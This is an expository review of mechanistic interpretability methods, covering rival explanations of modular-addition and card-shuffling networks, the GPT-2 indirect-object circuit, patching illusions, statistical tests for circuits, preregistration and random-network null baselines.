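Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda's algorithm the clock and asked whether other networks use it too. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59, one with ordinary attention, like Nanda's, and one with constant attention, which gave each input the same weight for every addition problem.

The clock has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), which attention can help with. Without attention of that kind, a network can easily add the two embeddings, and this leads to what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the points for a and b on the circle. The midpoint's coordinates are

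cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which line. It can do this with absolute values, which two ordinary neurons can compute between them. The final score is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22, because the midpoint moves towards the centre, where all the lines meet.

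In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. The clock formula would explain roughly 80% of the variance even in perfect pizza scores, so a 75% fit is about what we should expect from a network that does not use the clock. Someone who knew only the clock might still have accepted that fit. The other evidence for the clock would not have revealed the mistake. Both algorithms put the inputs on circles, so both produce periodic embeddings, and removing the important frequencies would damage either.

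The 95% fit in Nanda's network is too high for scores produced by the pizza algorithm alone, so Zhong's result narrowed Nanda's claim without overturning it. As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed constant attention into ordinary attention, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. However, only 34% of the team's one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the team left those networks' algorithms for later study.

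Two later papers dispute the division. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as using the same divide-and-conquer method. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further, concluding that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Moisescu-Pareja's team took all the neurons that share a frequency and plotted their combined input for every pair (a, b). The points would form a circle if attention had already added the angles, as in Zhong's description of the clock, but would fill a disc if the network had added the embeddings. The team found a disc in both kinds of network, including the clock network that Zhong's team had published. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable on this measure.

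The teams measured different stages of the computation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the inputs to the neurons, whereas Zhong and colleagues classified networks mainly by their outputs. On Zhong's scale, 0 means the distance between a and b fully determines the score of the correct answer, and 1 means the distance has no effect. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Both findings could be correct if the networks begin the same way but differ in how well later steps remove the effect of distance. Whether that makes one algorithm or two depends partly on how finely one divides algorithms. The part of Nanda's account most in doubt is where the multiplication happens, while the five frequencies and the final cosine scores have held up.

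### Shuffling five cards

The other dispute is about a harder task. A network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, as do the numbers in modular addition.

The first account began with theory. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) say the project started with a conversation at a party, and they credit Sam Marks with its central mathematical idea. One can write each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. Under this proposal, it then multiplies the result by the inverse matrix of each candidate answer and adds up the diagonal.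 This sum, called the trace, is largest for the correct answer. Nanda's rotations are the special case for modular addition.

They had several kinds of evidence. Traces from two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly those that the two families need. The researchers could read the product matrix from the neurons. Removing the directions that carried the larger family's product raised the loss from near zero to 7.55. But they did not show in detail how neurons that only add and cut off negative values would multiply four-by-four matrices.

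In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and began by "staring at the weights and activations". A histogram showed that one input's contribution to a neuron took only a few distinct values. All the shuffles that gave the same value belonged to a coset, for example the set of all shuffles that move card 1 to place 5.

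Their proposed mechanism tracks individual cards instead of multiplying matrices. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to place 3. The two shuffles together then move card 1 to place 5 only if the second moves the card in place 3 to place 5. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers, one that depends on where the first shuffle puts card 1 and one that depends on which place the second shuffle moves into place 5. The numbers cancel exactly when the two places match. Neurons like this for all 25 combinations of card and place are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

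Stander and colleagues argued that most of Chughtai's evidence fits this account equally well. For the larger family of matrices, the trace is one less than the number of cards that the true answer and the candidate put in the same place. A network that multiplied matrices and a network that counted matching cards could therefore give identical scores. Like a successful probe, reading a product matrix from the neurons does not establish which method the network uses. Stander's team could not find the matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

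The team also found that removing the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. When they replaced the neurons' usual function with an absolute value, which keeps the size of negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, the loss fell. Their account predicts this because what matters is whether the two numbers cancel, whereas the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

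### A third account and a stricter test

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. All the networks they examined had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. In Wu's account, the network learns a small set of vectors that every shuffle only rearranges, and uses neurons for every pair of vectors in the set.

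This explained why Chughtai's networks had learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, a result Chughtai and colleagues could not account for. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common family needs five vectors, and so at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The order in which Chughtai's networks favoured the families also matches the number of vectors each requires.

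Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. The program builds an idealised copy of the network from the explanation and calculates how far the real network could depart from it. If the explanation leaves too much unspecified, the calculation has to allow for the worst case, and the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero.

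They ran it on 100 networks. The coset account gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for all of them. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input, but gave a guarantee of 0% for roughly half. In many of these, the researchers found specific departures from their account, such as missing pairs of vectors.

A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is weaker evidence against it, because the problem may be in how someone translated the informal account into a program. Wu and colleagues concede that their translation of the coset account may have been too pessimistic. They claim to understand only about half of their networks.

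### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The disagreements raise the possibility that several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network can build XOR from simpler logic in more than one way, using different intermediate steps to get the same answers. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for "A without B" and "B without A" and answer yes if it finds either.

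The team first ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 valid labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be running. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

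Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

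The explanations conflict less than these totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count the same logic in different neurons as separate explanations, and some of the circuits may be redundant routes that all exist in the network. Still, the two algorithms describe different computations, and both passed a causal test perfectly. More data would not help much, because XOR has only four inputs apart from added noise. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

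Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a network, but they do need one to say which algorithm it uses, and for that they will need stricter criteria or several different kinds of evidence.

The problem seems to extend beyond toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different circuits with identical functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that its alternative circuits are not interchangeable. The amount of ambiguity may depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models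 and finds that alternative circuits are common when the model is unsure of its answer and rarer when it is confident.

### Would a prespecified test have separated the rivals?

It would have been easy to design a test that distinguished the clock from the pizza by their outputs. A researcher could have listed questions with the same answer, such as 4 + 4 and 2 + 6, decided in advance how large a difference in score would count, and measured it once. But someone had to think of the pizza first, and before that the natural test would have been a minimum fit for the clock formula. With a minimum of 90%, Nanda's network would have passed and Zhong's constant-attention network would have failed, though the two teams measured fit slightly differently. Both would have passed at 70%, and the test would have missed the problem.

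The card-shuffling accounts are harder to separate. A test of the output scores would have been useless, even if prespecified, because both accounts allow the same scores. Stander's team could say beforehand which interventions should break the network, which makes the interventions look more decisive. But Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset account cannot be true and got results in the same direction. A good prespecified test would have included a comparison network like that one and each account's prediction for it.

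A fixed test can also fail because it uses the wrong concepts. Researchers who looked for waves in networks trained on modular multiplication found all the frequencies mixed together, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. A prespecified test for a few strong waves would have been clearly negative. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before repeating, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers arranged by exponent, a few clear waves appeared, and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents.

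## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: testing an explanation found by searching

Unlike the small arithmetic networks, a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so an explanation based on one set of prompts may fail on others. One of the most closely studied examples is how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched the model's 144 attention heads and, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, reported a circuit of 26 heads that is responsible for most of this behavior.

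They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This gap averaged 3.56, which means the model gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. It scored the right name higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. But the average probability of the right name was only 49%, since other words could also come next, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is 79.7%.

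### Tracing the answer backwards

Ordinary activation patching changes everything a head influences, directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to isolate direct influence. They ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John, then on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". They then reran the first sentence but sent one head's activation from the second sentence to a single destination, such as the output. Every other head received its normal input. If the score gap fell, the head had contributed directly to the right answer.

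Three heads in the last few layers caused a large drop when the output was the destination, and two others caused a large rise. The team then used the three heads as the destination and found four earlier heads that determine where those three attend. They repeated this until they reached the names in the sentence.

| Group of heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
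| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | Record the same thing by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, use this record to steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
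| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if researchers disable the name movers |

In short, the model finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.)

The team alternated between searching and running small tests. After finding the three name movers, for example, they hypothesized that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads rely more on the repeated name's position than on which name it was.

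When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the score gap unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. Judging the name movers by ablation alone would therefore have suggested that they hardly matter. The team suspects that GPT-2 learned this redundancy because its training randomly switched off parts of the network. Their account also has a large gap because they studied only attention heads. The model could still do the task with any one of the MLPs after the first disabled, but not with all of them disabled.

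### Scoring the circuit

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that each contain three different names. The score gap was then 3.10, 87% of the full model's 3.56. They call this closeness "faithfulness."

Faithfulness alone is not enough to identify the right circuit. The team also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its score gap was within 0.1 of the full model's. This smaller circuit is more faithful than the 26-head one, although it omits ten heads that the team had good reason to include.

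Their second criterion, completeness, addresses this. Suppose a model has two redundant routes to the answer and a researcher has found one. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but if the researcher disables that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works. Let F be the average score gap, C the circuit, M the full model and K a set of heads to disable. The incompleteness score is

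|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

and it should be small for every K inside the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so the team sampled them. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small scores, and the circuit looked complete. The team then searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time to make the score as large as possible. This search found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's gap. The smaller circuit did clearly worse on random sets and groups but about equally badly on the worst case.

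The third criterion, minimality, requires that removing any head in the circuit changes the circuit's performance once some other set of heads has been removed. Every head passed, but the test was easy. The smallest change was about 1% of the full gap, the paper gives no threshold for passing, and the team could choose a different set of other heads to remove for each head tested.

Neel Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* presents the work as an example of how to reverse engineer real models rigorously. The completeness test supports that view, because the team already had two favourable results and still searched for a set of heads that would break their explanation. They published the failure even though they could not explain it, as most of the sets that broke the circuit had no obvious meaning.

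### When both names are repeated

If GPT-2 chooses a name by dropping the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the mention of the trip to the store and the mention of John's gift. The model then ranked John, the wrong name, above Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The prediction was only half successful, because an algorithm that drops every repeated name would have no name left, yet the model still ranked Mary higher about three times in four. The team also admits that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

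Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences, including some that mention Mary three times and John twice.

| Sentences | Full model's gap | Circuit's gap | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

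The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers score circuits. The original circuit has a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such path from a second "Mary", because the original sentences never repeat her name. Scoring the circuit means cutting every path outside it, so the heads could detect only John's repetition, and the circuit always suppressed John, the wrong answer. In the full model, information about Mary's repetition also reaches these heads.

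When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the new sentences, they found all the same heads, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped with those in the original circuit. The heads that Wang's team found have therefore held up better than either the simple algorithm or the faithfulness score.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Researchers who have found the right heads often want to know which direction in the activations carries a particular piece of information. They can patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change a model's behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

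Suppose a layer's activation is just two numbers. The first is 1 when Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 when John does, but the rest of the network ignores it. The second is always 0, although the rest of the network would respond if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. To patch from activation a into activation b along a direction v of length one, a researcher computes

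b + (v·a − v·b)v,

where v·a is how far a extends along v. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Patching along the first number gives (1, 0), which changes nothing downstream. Patching along the second changes nothing at all, since it is 0 in both. But take the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v·a is 0.71 and v·b is −0.71, and the patched activation is (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it never has on real sentences, and the output changes. It looks as though the diagonal carries the order of the names, but the network never used it for that.

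MLPs have many such directions. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that determines which position the name movers avoid. In an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, they trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. Wang's team had found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov's team measured how much of the score gap between the right and wrong names the patch removed. A value over 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

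| What the researchers patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, even though that part by definition can't affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked, so the direction there probably does carry the signal. The team tested the MLP direction on new names, objects, places and templates, so its effect didn't come from overfitting to particular sentences. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

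### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard the results as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across neurons. Several of them had developed the method for training directions.

Wu and colleagues first argue that Makelov's test also rejects good explanations. Their example is a toy network from Makelov's paper, with one input x and three hidden units that hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies its input. The third unit carries the signal, but it has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They patched the third unit's value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, which changed the output from 1 to 5. Without the disconnected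 part, the output reached only 1.8, so 80% of the effect was gone.

This result depends on the direction's length. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues patched along the shortened version. If they had rescaled it to length one, as Makelov's definition of patching requires, the output would have been 5 again. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.) But the illusory direction also keeps its full effect with rescaling, so Makelov's test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. This is because the network has only one output number, so removing the disconnected part from any direction that affects it leaves the same direction. The MLP in GPT-2 writes 768 numbers, so the example is little evidence of how reliable the test is there.

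Wu and colleagues' objection to the measure is stronger. Patching the MLP direction reversed the model's preference in only 4.2% of sentences, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in the score gap can also mean very little. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the wrong name making up the rest, it removes half the gap without changing the answer. Makelov's paper had anticipated this objection, noting that several parts of a circuit often contribute to the same task, so three parts that each remove half the gap would together reverse the answer.

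The two teams disagree less about what happens in GPT-2 than about whether to call it an illusion. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers: patching the residual stream reversed the answer in about 70% of sentences, and patching the MLP reversed it in 4%. Neither team thinks the MLP carries the signal, and a researcher who required half the answers to reverse would have rejected the MLP patch. In a larger model, Makelov and colleagues found patches that reversed answers completely, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches also depended on a disconnected part of the direction. But each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, which Wu and colleagues rightly criticize. There is therefore stronger evidence that a patch can mislead when it partly succeeds than when it fully succeeds.

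The reply also supports Wang's finding that two of the circuit's S-inhibition heads mattered most in their layer. But patching the trained direction in those two heads alone reversed fewer than 20% of answers, so the signal is more spread out than the original account suggests.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests with fixed thresholds. They applied the tests to six published circuits, two of which researchers had built into a network by hand, so the right answer was known. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

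- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%) and lower on the rest.
- Independence: once researchers disable the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing most connections that the researchers had added at random.

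The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, and about 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness. Of the three other circuits discovered in trained networks, one passed two tests, another passed a single test, and the third passed none. Both hand-built circuits passed all three tests.

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit scoring 1% below the model on every sentence would fail, although most people would call it an excellent explanation. The first two tests can be too lenient. A circuit passes them unless the data show a clear difference, so a small sample would make passing easier. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often their tests miss real differences.

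They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This rules out luck, but an incomplete circuit could also pass the test, because even random circuits this large can miss connections the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it will include all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

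With one common way of replacing activations, disabling the indirect-object circuit did more damage than disabling the entire model, which again raised doubts about the measure. This did not happen with a different replacement method.

### How much do circuits vary?

Wang's team found their circuit mostly by hand. Researchers now often use programs that estimate the importance of every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuits depend on the choice of prompts. They used three tasks, including the indirect-object task, and three models with up to about a billion weights. For each, they made 100 new data sets by bootstrap resampling (drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed) and reran the whole search on every data set.

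Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Resampling the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Newly generated prompts gave an average of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts 0.799. The higher overlap for new prompts is odd, because two fresh samples of the same size should differ about as much as two resamples do.

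Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual sentences, the standard deviation across sentences was often close to half the average. With the faster approximation that most programs use, it was often larger than the average.

Changing the program's settings could produce almost entirely different circuits. For the indirect-object task in one model, one setting produced an overlap of only 0.07 with the typical circuit. But these circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations. Their differences are therefore less worrying than differences between good explanations would be, and they are not direct evidence against Wang's circuit.

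Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more resamples before calling a circuit stable. They distinguish instability from non-identifiability because more data or a better approximation might fix instability but not non-identifiability.

### Stated assumptions and fixed pass marks

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers who make a causal claim about a network should state the assumptions the claim depends on, test at least one, and say what would change if an assumption failed. They list three assumptions for patching: the circuit includes all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the measure reflects the property of interest. Makelov's experiments concern the second assumption, and Nainani's the third.

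Their evidence that researchers neglect to state these assumptions is weak. They read ten deliberately chosen papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions. Two people then coded 30 papers from the abstracts and basic details alone, which can't show what is in the main text. They also record Wang's paper as having no test that could have falsified its claims, which seems unfair because its completeness test did find a failure. The proposal is still sensible, because it takes only a paragraph and gives critics specific assumptions to challenge. But it probably wouldn't have prevented the problem with dormant pathways, because someone would have had to think of those pathways before listing them.

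Another approach is to set numerical pass marks before the analysis. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four for a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. An explanation had to reproduce the network's outputs and weights to within fixed error limits, and its predictions about the effects of patching and ablation had to correlate with the measured effects at more than 0.99.

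On the main network, the explanation failed the test for outputs, with an error 1.74 times the limit. It passed the other three tests, but McCann notes that these passes were trivial. The explanation was a tidied copy of the network, so its weights matched automatically, and the method for predicting effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. The nontrivial test was on networks trained from other random starts, where the explanation clearly failed, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann found that the networks appeared to store similar information in rotated coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network was useless on another, but it worked almost as well as on the original once a single rotation aligned the two networks' activations.

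So a failed prespecified test led to a discovery, which is a good argument for such tests. The study is also a warning that a fixed pass mark is worth little if the researcher can still change what it applies to. McCann reports one deviation from the original plan, a change to the training procedure that made the pass mark for outputs attainable. But the paper also describes changes to how the explanation was built and how effects were predicted. The original predictions would have failed on all five networks, with correlations from −0.63 to 0.59, and the method that replaced them is the one that could hardly fail.

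Several other interpretability studies from 2026 registered predictions that turned out wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) predicted that a language model would express more confidence in its answers after a user tried to mislead it, but its confidence fell. A second prediction, that a direction in the activations would forecast correct answers better than the model's stated confidence, also failed. The study reports both failures and labels nearly everything else exploratory. In Google's Gemma model, *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found the reverse of the geometric pattern it had set out to support.

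Registered studies also need rules for results that are neither clear passes nor clear failures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) had a rule to report a clear trend that missed its threshold as a failed test, along with the size of the trend. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) has a useful category between registered and exploratory, for analyses that the researchers came up with late but whose interpretation they wrote down before seeing the result. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists its deviations from the plan and when the researchers decided on each.

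These studies show that researchers can keep exploring after they register. But because careful researchers may be more likely to register, the studies can't establish that registration makes interpretability research more accurate.

### Exploring on one set and confirming on another

New prompts take little effort to write, so interpretability researchers can easily explore on one set of data and confirm on another. Someone studying the indirect-object task could explore with ten of the 15 templates, write down the circuit and the score it must reach, and then test it once on the other five. GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary computer, so researchers have little excuse for reporting a circuit's score only on the sentences they used to find it.

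The fresh data have to match the claim. New names test whether the circuit depends on particular names, and new templates test whether it depends on the wording. Neither shows that training would produce the same circuit again. A claim about how transformers generally solve the task needs that evidence, but Wang's claim doesn't, because it was about one trained model. For small networks, researchers can get the evidence by training again from a different random start. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes an especially clean version, in which the researchers chose three random starts in advance, trained the networks and didn't examine them until the registered replication. Only a few companies can do this with the largest models, and even they would rarely pay for a second training run just to check a circuit.

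Fresh data protect against patterns that arise by chance in the first set, but not against a measure that is wrong in the same way every time. Makelov's MLP direction, for example, still worked on new names and templates. In Nainani's experiment, the circuit recovered 259% of the model's score gap, so it would have met a prespecified rule requiring at least 80%, however many new sentences were tested. An upper limit would have caught that error, but only if someone had thought to set one. A more general precaution is to try the measure first on cases where the answer is known, as Shi and colleagues did with hand-built circuits.

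A new investigator is not always an independent check. Researchers have begun to evaluate AI agents by asking them to rediscover published circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 could describe the indirect-object circuit from memory, including the groups of heads and some individual head numbers, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An agent that reports this circuit may have found it in GPT-2 or remembered it from the paper, and giving the agent new sentences would not show which.

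## Explanations found in random networks

Ordinary interpretability methods can produce a plausible explanation that depends little on the network under study, as an AI agent can by repeating a published circuit. One way to detect this is to run the same analysis on a null model, as neuroscientists did in 2009 with a dead fish.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods. Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

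The analysis had not been corrected for multiple comparisons. With 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001, about eight voxels should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels also have similar readings, so false positives tend to form convincing clusters. Bennett's team tried two standard corrections, and no voxel passed either, even at relaxed thresholds. The first correction controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of getting any false positives, as the Bonferroni correction does. The second controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. At a rate of 5%, a researcher who reports 200 findings should expect no more than about ten to be false.

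The researchers were making a point about their colleagues' statistics, though some bloggers thought the dead salmon was still thinking, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. In a longer paper, Bennett and colleagues examined 2008 brain-scan studies in five journals and found that between 60% and 75% had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had.

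### Sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. At every layer, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and found the main directions in which these averages varied. They then tested whether each direction correlated with the labels. Without a correction, some directions were significant at p < 0.05, as voxels had been in the salmon.

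They also trained a probe on each layer, and it predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove the weak correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still gives the word "awful" the same starting vector every time, so the activations keep some trace of which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn which traces go with bad reviews. The activations contain this information although the network never learned it, as in Modgil's untrained fluid-flow network.

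### Comparing a result with random networks

The remedy is to compare the probe with the same probe on random networks, instead of with guessing. The procedure works for any method that produces a score:

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record its score.
2. Make B networks with the same architecture and fresh random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each one, including any training of probes.
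4. Count the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one.
5. Compute p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).

The formula counts the trained network as one of B + 1 networks. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1). Suppose B is 20 and the probe gets 74% on the trained network. If no random network reaches 74%, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, p is 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is not significant.

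Twenty random networks are therefore enough for one test but not for many. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most about 0.0042 for a layer to pass, which requires at least 239 random networks. This takes little compute for a probe, because the random networks don't need training. It takes more for sparse autoencoders, because a separate one has to be trained on each random network.

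*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for sentiment with 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random networks. Doing better than guessing was therefore poor evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. The result doesn't prove that it learned nothing, and its advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers.

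Some results pass the test. When the researchers trained probes to identify parts of speech, the probes did better on the middle layers of BERT than on the random networks. In another experiment, they used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, compared with about 38% after random layers had processed the embeddings. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network their lead was about 25 standard deviations. Such a small lead can be that many standard deviations because the random networks all score nearly the same, so researchers should report the size of the improvement as well as its p-value.

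### Choosing what to randomise

The experiment with places kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. This is one of several null models that leave more of the original system intact and are useful for different questions.

| What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|
| Randomises all the weights | Did training produce the result, or would this architecture give it anyway? |
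| Randomises everything except the embeddings | Do the later layers add to what the embeddings already contain? |
| Randomises one block of the network | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Rotates the activations at random | Does the result depend on these particular directions? |
| Uses a partly trained network | How early in training does the result appear? |
| Shuffles the labels | Would the fitting procedure find something even with nothing to find? |

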